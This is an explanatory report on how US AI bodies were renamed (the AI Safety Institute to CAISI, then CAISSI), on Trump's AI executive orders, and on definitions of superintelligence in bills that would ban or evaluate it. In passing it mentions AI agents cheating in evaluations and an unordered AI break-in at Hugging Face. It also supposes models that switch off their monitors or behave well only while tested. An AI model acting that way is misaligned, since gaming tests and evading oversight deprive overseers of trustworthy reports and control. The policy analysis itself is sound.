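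In late 2024 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would have named the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, published on 29 May 2025, attributed the new name to two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the body kept largely the same responsibilities. Five days later Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. If the two sources were right, officials were still planning to keep "safety" in the name less than a week before they dropped it.

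In the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The center would test commercial AI systems, ensure they remained secure by national-security standards, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

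The old American remit is harder to piece together than the British one because no single paper set it out in the same detail. Part of it comes from the announcements of November 2023. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, quote the institute's two founding premises, that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". The agreements giving the institute access to companies' models, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, covered AI safety research, testing and evaluation.

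| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | For safety, security and testing | For security, with voluntary standards for industry |
| Risks to study | "The full spectrum", in Vice President Harris's words | "Demonstrable" risks to national security |
| Discrimination and privacy | Among the intended specialities | Not named |
| Marking AI-generated content | Named | Not named |
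| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, on safety research and testing | Voluntary, on capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Foreign AI systems | Not named | Compare them with American ones and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with partners on reducing risk | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards |
| Parent agency | NIST | NIST |

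Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". If it means risks that someone can show in a test, then a model that deceives its testers or breaks out of a sandbox could qualify as easily as one that writes a computer virus. But if it means risks that officials already accept as real, loss of control was probably excluded in June 2025. His three examples are all kinds of misuse or attack. He came closest to describing a misbehaving model with the phrase "covert, malicious behavior", which he applied to the AI systems of America's adversaries.

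The center's staff do not seem to have taken the narrow reading. They have published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a kind of model misbehaviour that does not involve a hostile user. Although the center had dropped "safety" from its name, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI.

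The biggest difference in the table is in international work. The old American institute was meant to agree on methods with other countries, and belonged to the international network of safety institutes. Lutnick's center was meant to represent American interests, and partly to protect American companies from other governments' rules. Britain announced nothing similar, and Kyle promised to share the British institute's research with allies.

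Only the British name replaced "safety" with "security", though people often describe both renamings that way. The American name has "standards", which are NIST's ordinary business, and "innovation", which is not a risk, although security appears throughout Lutnick's list of tasks. Both bodies had orders to test whether models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but a reader who knew only their names would expect the British one to study threats and the American one to help industry.

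### Whether the mission changed

The critics objected to different things in the two countries. In AI Now's statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would examine the dangers of such uses, including an enemy extracting sensitive data from a model trained on it. But she feared that officials would give models "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and then declare them fit for use. She wanted the evaluations kept separate from partnerships with industry.

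Her point about industry was fair to raise that day. The press release announcing the renaming also announced an agreement with Anthropic, a company whose models the institute tests, and quoted Anthropic's chief executive. But a different unit of the technology department had made that agreement, and the renaming didn't create the institute's dependence on companies, whose cooperation it had needed since 2023.

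The main critic in the United States was Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard, though his first reaction was mild. The day after the announcement, Carvão (2025) wrote that the administration had confirmed its commitment to AI standards while shifting the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". He also noted that Lutnick's language was somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick had promised both that standards would no longer limit innovators and that national-security standards would still apply to their products.

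A month later, Carvão was much more worried. He and two Harvard students argue that the change of name marks a move from reducing long-term risk towards speed and competition. They accept that security is well documented and easier to measure, but think it may be too narrow, because safety implies a wider commitment to minimise harm and prevent catastrophe. They also see industry's influence in the change. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House to turn the institute into a single "front door" to the government, and in June Lutnick made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact".

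An analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's planned AI action plan found that 41 per cent of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules, while close to 94 per cent of those from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. This is useful evidence about who wanted what, but it is little help in understanding the renaming, because the comments were about the action plan, and people who write to the government about AI are not a random sample of the public.

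Others thought very little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the new center a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was pleased that CAISI would look at security flaws and at the risks of both American and foreign models, and he thought the real question was whether Congress would give it enough money and authority. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the name signalled a turn away from safety but that, judging by its tasks, the body's main role seemed "more or less the same". Those tasks were guidance on security, voluntary agreements with companies, evaluations of models, and coordination with other agencies.

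Four months earlier, Carson had said something different about Britain. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that the institute's name might change "but the work needs to go on". He was making a plea, before anyone could know whether the work would continue. His group wanted both institutes to survive, and in 2025 their supporters had reason to stress how little had changed, because a body that seemed useful to the new administration was less likely to lose its staff.

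Carson and FedScoop make the stronger case about the testing of models. CAISI kept its place in NIST, its voluntary agreements and its evaluations, and the Transformer article reported a year later that testing had continued as before. But the "core mission" is the same only if it was always about weapons and cyberattacks. The stated remit no longer included discrimination, privacy or the marking of AI-generated content, and the purpose of the work abroad had nearly reversed. Carvão and colleagues are right about those changes, but they go too far when they write that the new name "codifies governing intent". The name came in a press release, which does not codify anything, and a later commerce secretary could undo it with another one.

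### The consortium and the testing agreements

NIST continued to remove the word "safety" in 2026. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for "frontier AI national security testing". CAISI said it had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, although Lutnick had originally put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. Companies still take part voluntarily, and often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do.

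At the end of the month NIST renamed its AI Safety Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The consortium is a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement. The National (2026) quoted NIST as saying the name should reflect "newly expanded goals", including innovation and the adoption of AI.

The US consortium dropped "safety" from its name but still plans to work on bias. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of its six task groups covers the bias and limitations of generative AI. Another covers risks and impacts, and a third covers chemical and biological security. In Britain, by contrast, Kyle had told the renamed institute not to work on bias. The US task groups are only evidence of what the consortium plans to do. FedScoop found it unclear what the consortium had done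 since 2024, because NIST had not published records of its meetings or results.

CAISI's description of itself moved further from testing for dangers. In slides from March 2026 (NIST, 2026), the center lists five areas of focus: spreading AI use through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. None of the five is about testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, though the center was still running such tests.

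### Executive Order 14409

Trump's AI order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has "security" in its title, and most of its text concerns computer security.

The first group of instructions covers cyber defence. Trump gave the Department of War (the Pentagon) and the committee responsible for national-security systems 30 days to make it a priority. The Department of Homeland Security had the same deadline to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, expand programmes that use AI for defence, and help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

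The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, check that they were real, and decide which to patch first. A model that can quickly find hundreds of flaws helps defenders only if someone sorts the results and gets the repairs to the right people before an attacker finds the same flaws. The budget office had to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, and the personnel office had to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

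The second group of instructions concerns the models themselves, and agencies had 60 days to carry them out. They were to develop a secret set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. Under this scheme a developer can:

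- ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, including those who use AI agents to steal data.

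Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government, while Trump's lets them choose whether to approach it. Biden's order also considered whether a model could help with weapons or evade human control, but Trump's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. Trump's order would therefore not cover a model that could teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking, or one that deceived its developers in ways unrelated to cyberattacks. CAISI could still test for the virus risk under its own agreements.

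The order never uses the word "safety", and it uses "security" in several senses. Trump wrote of hardening American systems against attack, of protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, and of "global AI dominance". The section on crime deals with people who misuse AI, and seems to assume that there is always such a person. It therefore fit poorly with the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, which no person had ordered.

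The order does not mention CAISI either. The commerce secretary has a consulting role, through the director of NIST, while the NSA decides on each model. A year after Lutnick made CAISI the main point of contact for industry, Trump gave the most important judgement about frontier models to an intelligence agency.

### A second American renaming

CAISI kept its name for about sixteen months. After Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA used the new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* on 12 October. In November, the Associated Press still explained what the center had been called "until recently", and its headline, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), described it as a center for AI safety.

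This time the center's tasks hardly changed. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center still concentrates on "demonstrable risks", relies on voluntary agreements, and opposes burdensome regulation abroad. The page also still uses some older names. The list includes the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, and a post further down the page is about cheating on "AI agent evaluations".

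## What "superintelligence" meant before the White House adopted it

Until September 2026, "superintelligence" usually referred to a hypothetical AI system. Researchers used the word for one far more capable than any human. Some companies aimed to build it, and some American lawmakers wanted to make building it a crime. The White House's "Super Intelligence" is a much broader term that covers everything federal law defines as AI.

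### Bostrom's definition

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word's use in AI policy. According to Business Today's *What is 'super intelligence'?*, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines even more intelligent than itself. Researchers usually start from a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. It argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

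Instead of "much smarter", which had no number attached, Bostrom (1998) wrote "greatly outperforms" in *FAQ*, an answer he posted online that August. This is a little easier to check, because an examiner can compare two performances without first deciding what intelligence is. He also mentioned a distinction between weak superintelligence, roughly a human-like mind running much faster, and strong superintelligence, a mind that is better in kind. A weakly superintelligent machine that did a good chemist's yearly work in a day would be far ahead of any chemist, even if a chemist could eventually have had all the same ideas.

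"Practically every field" allows only a few exceptions. Bostrom's definition includes social skills, which rules out a machine that is brilliant at physics but can't negotiate or tell when someone is upset.

Bostrom compared the machine only with the best individual people. It has to beat leading mathematicians at mathematics and leading diplomats at diplomacy, but it could meet his definition and still achieve less in physics than all the world's physicists working together. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but he did not count them as superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

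Bostrom left open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious. His definition also doesn't require the machine to have its own goals, act without instructions, or be dangerous, so an obedient and harmless system could qualify. He and others have argued that superintelligence would be dangerous, but danger wasn't part of the word's meaning until legislators began to write definitions.

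### A chess program and a frontier model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is also broad, but the system has to be more capable. American legislators have used the term AGI too. Under a Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense*, senior Pentagon officials would have formed a committee on AGI by April 2026.

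A chess program is the reverse of AGI. The best programs have been far stronger than any human for many years, so at chess they pass the hardest part of Bostrom's test, but they fail the rest because they can do nothing else.

Current frontier models are harder to classify. They write software, translate and discuss tax law, a breadth the chess program lacks. This makes it hard to defend the way Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* classes ChatGPT and similar assistants as narrow AI, together with image recognition. The article's better reason for not calling them superintelligent is that they still invent facts, misunderstand instructions and make mistakes in tasks with many steps. A model could outdo specialists in several fields and still fail Bostrom's test because it is unreliable in others.

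Whether such a model is already AGI depends mostly on which humans it has to match. It may be better than a typical adult at most written tasks but worse than an experienced professional at running a project for a month. Its abilities are also uneven, so it could become superhuman at some tasks before it counts as AGI. For example, it could surpass the best human hackers while still being a poor office manager.

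### The companies' goal and the call for a ban

Companies took up the word as a goal, and in 2025 some named teams after it. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own aims. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November under Mustafa Suleyman, who said he wanted a "humanist superintelligence" that stayed under human control. Both phrases make the word sound friendlier. Zuckerberg's also seems to loosen its meaning, because a very good personal assistant need not be better than the best humans at practically everything.

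Campaigners used the word in its stricter sense. The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is very close to Bostrom's definition. The introduction also notes that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade, and lists the dangers people associate with it: economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security, and possibly human extinction.

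Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* records the signatories' one-sentence demand for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories did not name anyone to judge whether these conditions had been met.

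Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October. Besides the prince and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, the early signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the statement, counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of the month. They included:

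- eight Nobel laureates, and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell
- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and Sir Richard Branson
- Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster
- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and seven former members of Congress from both parties
- researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

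The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The definition may have helped because it described a machine that doesn't exist, so people could oppose it without giving up an existing product. By contrast, a 2023 open letter had asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months.

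By December 2025, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. Its campaigners told them that specialised AI could help science and medicine, but that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. The American statement uses the word in the same sense, while the White House uses it very differently.

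### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The word had reached Congress a few weeks before the statement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. They define "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

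- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"
- it can potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, with grave risks to humanity

This definition requires much less ability than Bostrom's. The AI only has to match humans, and only in most domains, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. But the senators also made danger part of the definition. A machine that was better than every human at everything and could not escape human control would meet Bostrom's definition but not Hawley and Blumenthal's.

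The bill would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused, or released such a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. These duties depend on computing power, not on the bill's definition of superintelligence. The definition affects what the department would study. The bill would not ban superintelligence, but the department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly including nationalisation.

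In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, calls the bill an exciting step with a handful of small problems. However, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no Senate action since the day the senators introduced the bill, when it was referred to the commerce committee.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

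Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first used the word "superintelligence" in a bill about data centers. He introduced *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026. A Senate draft (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes the *Statement on Superintelligence* among the reasons for the moratorium.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged. None of the AI systems involved was a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of the AI they already have, which supports the bill's pause on advanced AI more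 directly than its permanent ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published with the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A current frontier model arguably does that already, so the ban might have applied to products on sale. Their release introducing the bill on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". They may have raised the threshold to avoid banning existing products. It is still lower than Bostrom's, since the AI does not have to beat the best humans or win by a wide margin.

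Both versions have an alternative test. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced bill also counts a system as a superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It does not have to be good at anything else. A system with superhuman skill at designing viruses and no other talent would not be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but it might be one under this bill.

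Besides the permanent ban, Sanders and Casar want a pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or release any that were not already public. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan.

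Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

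Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Senate bill, S. 5493, is still in the commerce committee, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, is still in the oversight committee.

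The bill's prospects may improve a little. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and TechRadar reported in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it. The day before Sanders introduced it, Trump told the United Nations that America would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

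### What a regulator would have to measure

The table compares the two bills with the definitions from outside government.

| Definition | How good, compared with humans | In how many fields | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter than the best | Practically every field | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Significantly better than all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
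| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods and be potentially able to modify itself past human control |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Equal or better | A broad range of domains or tasks | None, and the ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September 2026 | Better | Most domains | None, and the ability to destroy or disempower humanity is enough by itself |

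To apply the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, officials would need a list of domains, tests for each one, and human scores for comparison. The result could depend on how they drew up the list. Suppose a model equals or beats humans in five of ten domains, including mathematics, which falls short of "most". If officials then split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the model equals or beats humans in all three, it would meet the definition with seven domains out of twelve. Officials would also have to decide which humans to compare the model with, because it can beat a typical adult at tax law and still lose to a tax lawyer.

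Officials would then have to find out how long the model can work without help, perhaps by giving it a small business to run for several weeks. The last condition is the hardest to test. They could put the model in a sandbox and see whether it tries to rewrite its own code or switch off its monitors, but a model that recognised the test might behave well until it was over. Because the definition includes AI that someone could "easily" modify, officials would also have to guess what abilities an outsider could add with a little extra training or better tools.

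Testing the first part of the Sanders–Casar definition would require the same list and human scores, but the system would have to beat those scores, not just match them. Nobody can safely test the second part directly. Officials would have to test hacking, virus design, persuasion and resistance to being shut down separately, then judge whether those abilities together amount to a threat to humanity. The answer might also depend on what the system controls, since a system that controls a laboratory can carry out plans that the same system on an isolated computer cannot.

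Computing power is much easier to measure. Before training starts, a developer can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. That is probably why both pairs of sponsors based the immediate duties in their bills on it. But it is a rough guide to ability, because better training methods produce equally capable models with fewer operations. Sanders and Casar would have the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

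Another problem with a ban on development is that nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, so a company could build a superintelligence before anyone could show that it had. The recklessness requirement would probably protect developers who had no reason to expect this, but not those who saw warning signs and carried on. Sanders and Casar seem to have expected that someone might build one anyway, because they made the department responsible for supervising the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

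## The American order to write "Super Intelligence" for AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. In the order, "Super Intelligence" (SI) includes everything that federal law defines as artificial intelligence, even an ordinary spam filter. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the order on 2 October (volume 91, page 63129).

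### How the order came about

Trump complained about the word "artificial" as early as July 2025. In September 2026 he proposed "super intelligence" for government documents and backed the idea with social media polls, as Tech Times UK reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and called for the United States to drop the word. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that evening that the new name was already a term of art. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the name at the UN Security Council the next day, almost a week before any order required it.

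On the morning of 29 September, Trump previewed the order at the launch of America.gov, a government website. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," he said, according to MeriTalk. He then had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives to discuss AI's risks, and signed the order a few hours later. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the order's full text.

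### Which documents the order covers

In section 1 Trump gives a different reason from the one he gave at the UN. He writes that American scientists named the field seventy years ago, and that today's frontier systems far exceed what they envisioned. By this argument, the term "artificial intelligence" is out of date, whether or not it sounds fake. But the argument covers only frontier systems, while the new name also applies to old and simple ones.

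Section 2 requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". They do not have to change existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents.

That exemption means agencies don't have to change old reports, but they still may, as far as other laws allow. The order also doesn't explain how to treat a web page from 2024 that is still online, which is part of a website but arguably also a historical document, so each agency has had to decide for itself.

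Section 1 ends with Trump's more puzzling policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". He does not define an applicable setting or repeat the phrase in the instructions. It could mean that officials should not write "formerly AI" after the new name. It could also mean that they should ignore a letter or a bid from a company that writes "AI". The law firm Arnold & Porter takes the second possibility seriously enough to advise companies, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), to choose their words carefully in proposals, filings and replies to agencies. The milder reading seems more likely, because section 2 lists only things that agencies write themselves.

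The order applies only to the executive branch, so Congress, the courts, the states and private companies can still write "AI". It contains no penalties, though an official who ignored it might get into trouble with a superior. Section 4 has the usual clause saying that nobody can use the order to sue the government.

Trump's own language has been much stronger. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. He did not mention a punishment, and the post did not change the order.

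### The borrowed definition

In section 3 of the order, Trump uses the definition of artificial intelligence from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. According to the text on govinfo, the government's site for legal documents, such systems make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. They take in information from machines or people, turn it into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

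A spam filter does all of this. Its owner sets the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. The program reads each new message, compares it with a model it has built from earlier messages, and decides whether to deliver it. The statute sets no minimum level of ability, so "Super Intelligence" covers a filter that makes many mistakes as well as the best frontier model.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Trump's Executive Order 14179 used the same definition, although the three orders have very different policies.

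The definition also has a limited reach. Congress wrote it for one chapter of the code, which set up a national programme of AI research. Other laws and many contracts also use it, but it does not replace the definitions in laws that have their own. The same chapter names several public bodies, including the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, whose members had argued in 2024 for a broad meaning of "safety". A statute sets the committee's legal name, so Trump cannot change it by executive order. He could more easily rename the testing center at NIST, because its earlier name came from a press release.

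### One system in several documents

Suppose the Coast Guard uses a program that predicts where a drifting boat will be in six hours. It bought the program in 2025 under a contract for "an artificial intelligence system as defined in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". After the order, the term for the program depends on the document.

| Document | Name for the program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Coast Guard web page, updated in November 2026 | Super Intelligence | Section 2 covers websites |
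| The 2025 contract | Artificial intelligence | Section 2 exempts contracts already issued |
| A new contract, signed in 2027 | Super Intelligence, probably with a reference to the statute's definition of AI | The exemption is only for older contracts |
| The statute | Artificial intelligence | Only Congress can change it |

The program and the contractor's duties are the same in every row. If the 2025 contract required the contractor to test the program for errors twice a year, it still has to do so.

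Confusion would be most likely in an amendment to the old contract. If the Coast Guard added a clause in 2027 about "the SI system", the contractor might wonder whether this meant the program it had already supplied or something more advanced. A sentence stating that "SI" in the amendment means the same as "artificial intelligence" in the contract would settle it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes the likely effects on contractors as mostly administrative for now, and recommends that they ask agencies to confirm that requirements are unchanged.

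The new term also makes documents harder to find. A search for "artificial intelligence" will find the old contract and the statute but may miss the new web page. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that doesn't mention artificial intelligence may simply be using the new name. Researchers who count how often agencies write about AI could likewise see a sudden fall in late 2026 only because agencies had followed the order and changed terms.

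### The draft definition for Congress

Lawyers have paid most attention to the second half of section 3. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology, Kratsios, 60 days to send him draft legislation defining Super Intelligence. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI, propose matching changes to other statutes, and recommend anything else the president or agencies should do.

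Trump asked for a definition that reflects the capabilities he described in section 1, where he credits frontier systems with helping people do what used to be impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. The order's present definition also covers spam filters, which have none of those capabilities. It is therefore far broader than the definition Trump wants Congress to adopt, unless Kratsios reads the request loosely.

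He could propose changing only the term. Every federal law on AI would then cover the same systems as before, but the definition would reflect very little of section 1. He could instead limit Super Intelligence to frontier systems. If that narrower term replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, those laws would no longer apply to the Coast Guard's drift program or to a hiring model, and companies that sell simple systems might escape duties they have now. If Congress kept the old term for everything else, agencies would again need both terms.

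Mondaq says the draft might expand the definition, while Arnold & Porter's lawyers say only that the definition could become broader or narrower. Mondaq says the laws that could change include the one that set up the national AI research programme, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws behind the AI work of NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. It adds that the draft could try to override state laws on AI. This is a guess, because the order doesn't mention state laws, but a company would have more trouble if federal and state rules used different words with different definitions.

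Mondaq also treats Kratsios's speech to the Security Council as a likely basis for the draft. In it, he argued that SI would bring growth and scientific discovery, and that governments should not create international bodies that could hold back innovation. He also praised American work on testing models, on cybersecurity and on prosecuting harmful uses. The speech shows which policies he favours, but it is little help in predicting the definition, because a government could pursue all of those policies under a broad or a narrow definition.

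The draft was due on 28 November. Nobody seems to have published it by then or reported that Trump had received it. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since he had to send the draft only to the president, and Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that the order does not say whether the draft will become public.

Even a finished draft would not change the law until Congress passed it. From January, Democrats will control both chambers, and some of them, along with Sanders, want to ban superintelligence. If Congress passed both the draft and a ban, federal law would use almost the same term for a technology the government promotes and one it prohibits.

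### How agencies complied

Several science agencies began with notices on their websites. NIST and the National Science Foundation announced in almost identical words that they were updating their communications to include "super intelligence" as directed. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports that the National Institutes of Health told readers they might see both terms during the transition. That notice helps readers, but it names the old term to explain the new one, and on a strict reading of section 1, officials are not supposed to acknowledge the old term at all.

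DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department's internal cable to staff applied to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

The Navy issued more detailed instructions in the same week. Simkins (2026), in *A 'super' rebrand*, quotes a memo that applied immediately to letters from admirals, operation orders, wargame documents, teaching material and reports to Congress. Senior commanders had 30 days to review their public releases, internal websites and presentations, and then had to report that they had finished. Under the memo, staff could not "use or endorse" the old terms in any official capacity. They would keep the original wording when citing existing laws "until conforming congressional amendments are enacted", which assumes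 that Congress will pass them. Simkins' newspaper, Military Times, asked what would happen to a sailor who said "artificial intelligence", but had no answer by publication.

The memo has one requirement that could go beyond vocabulary. New or updated doctrine on autonomous systems, or on systems that help commanders make decisions, must reflect "Super Intelligence" governance. This might only mean using the new name in the headings. But if the Navy later attaches its own rules to the phrase, such as who must approve an autonomous weapon, the memo will have had a practical effect that the executive order did not require.

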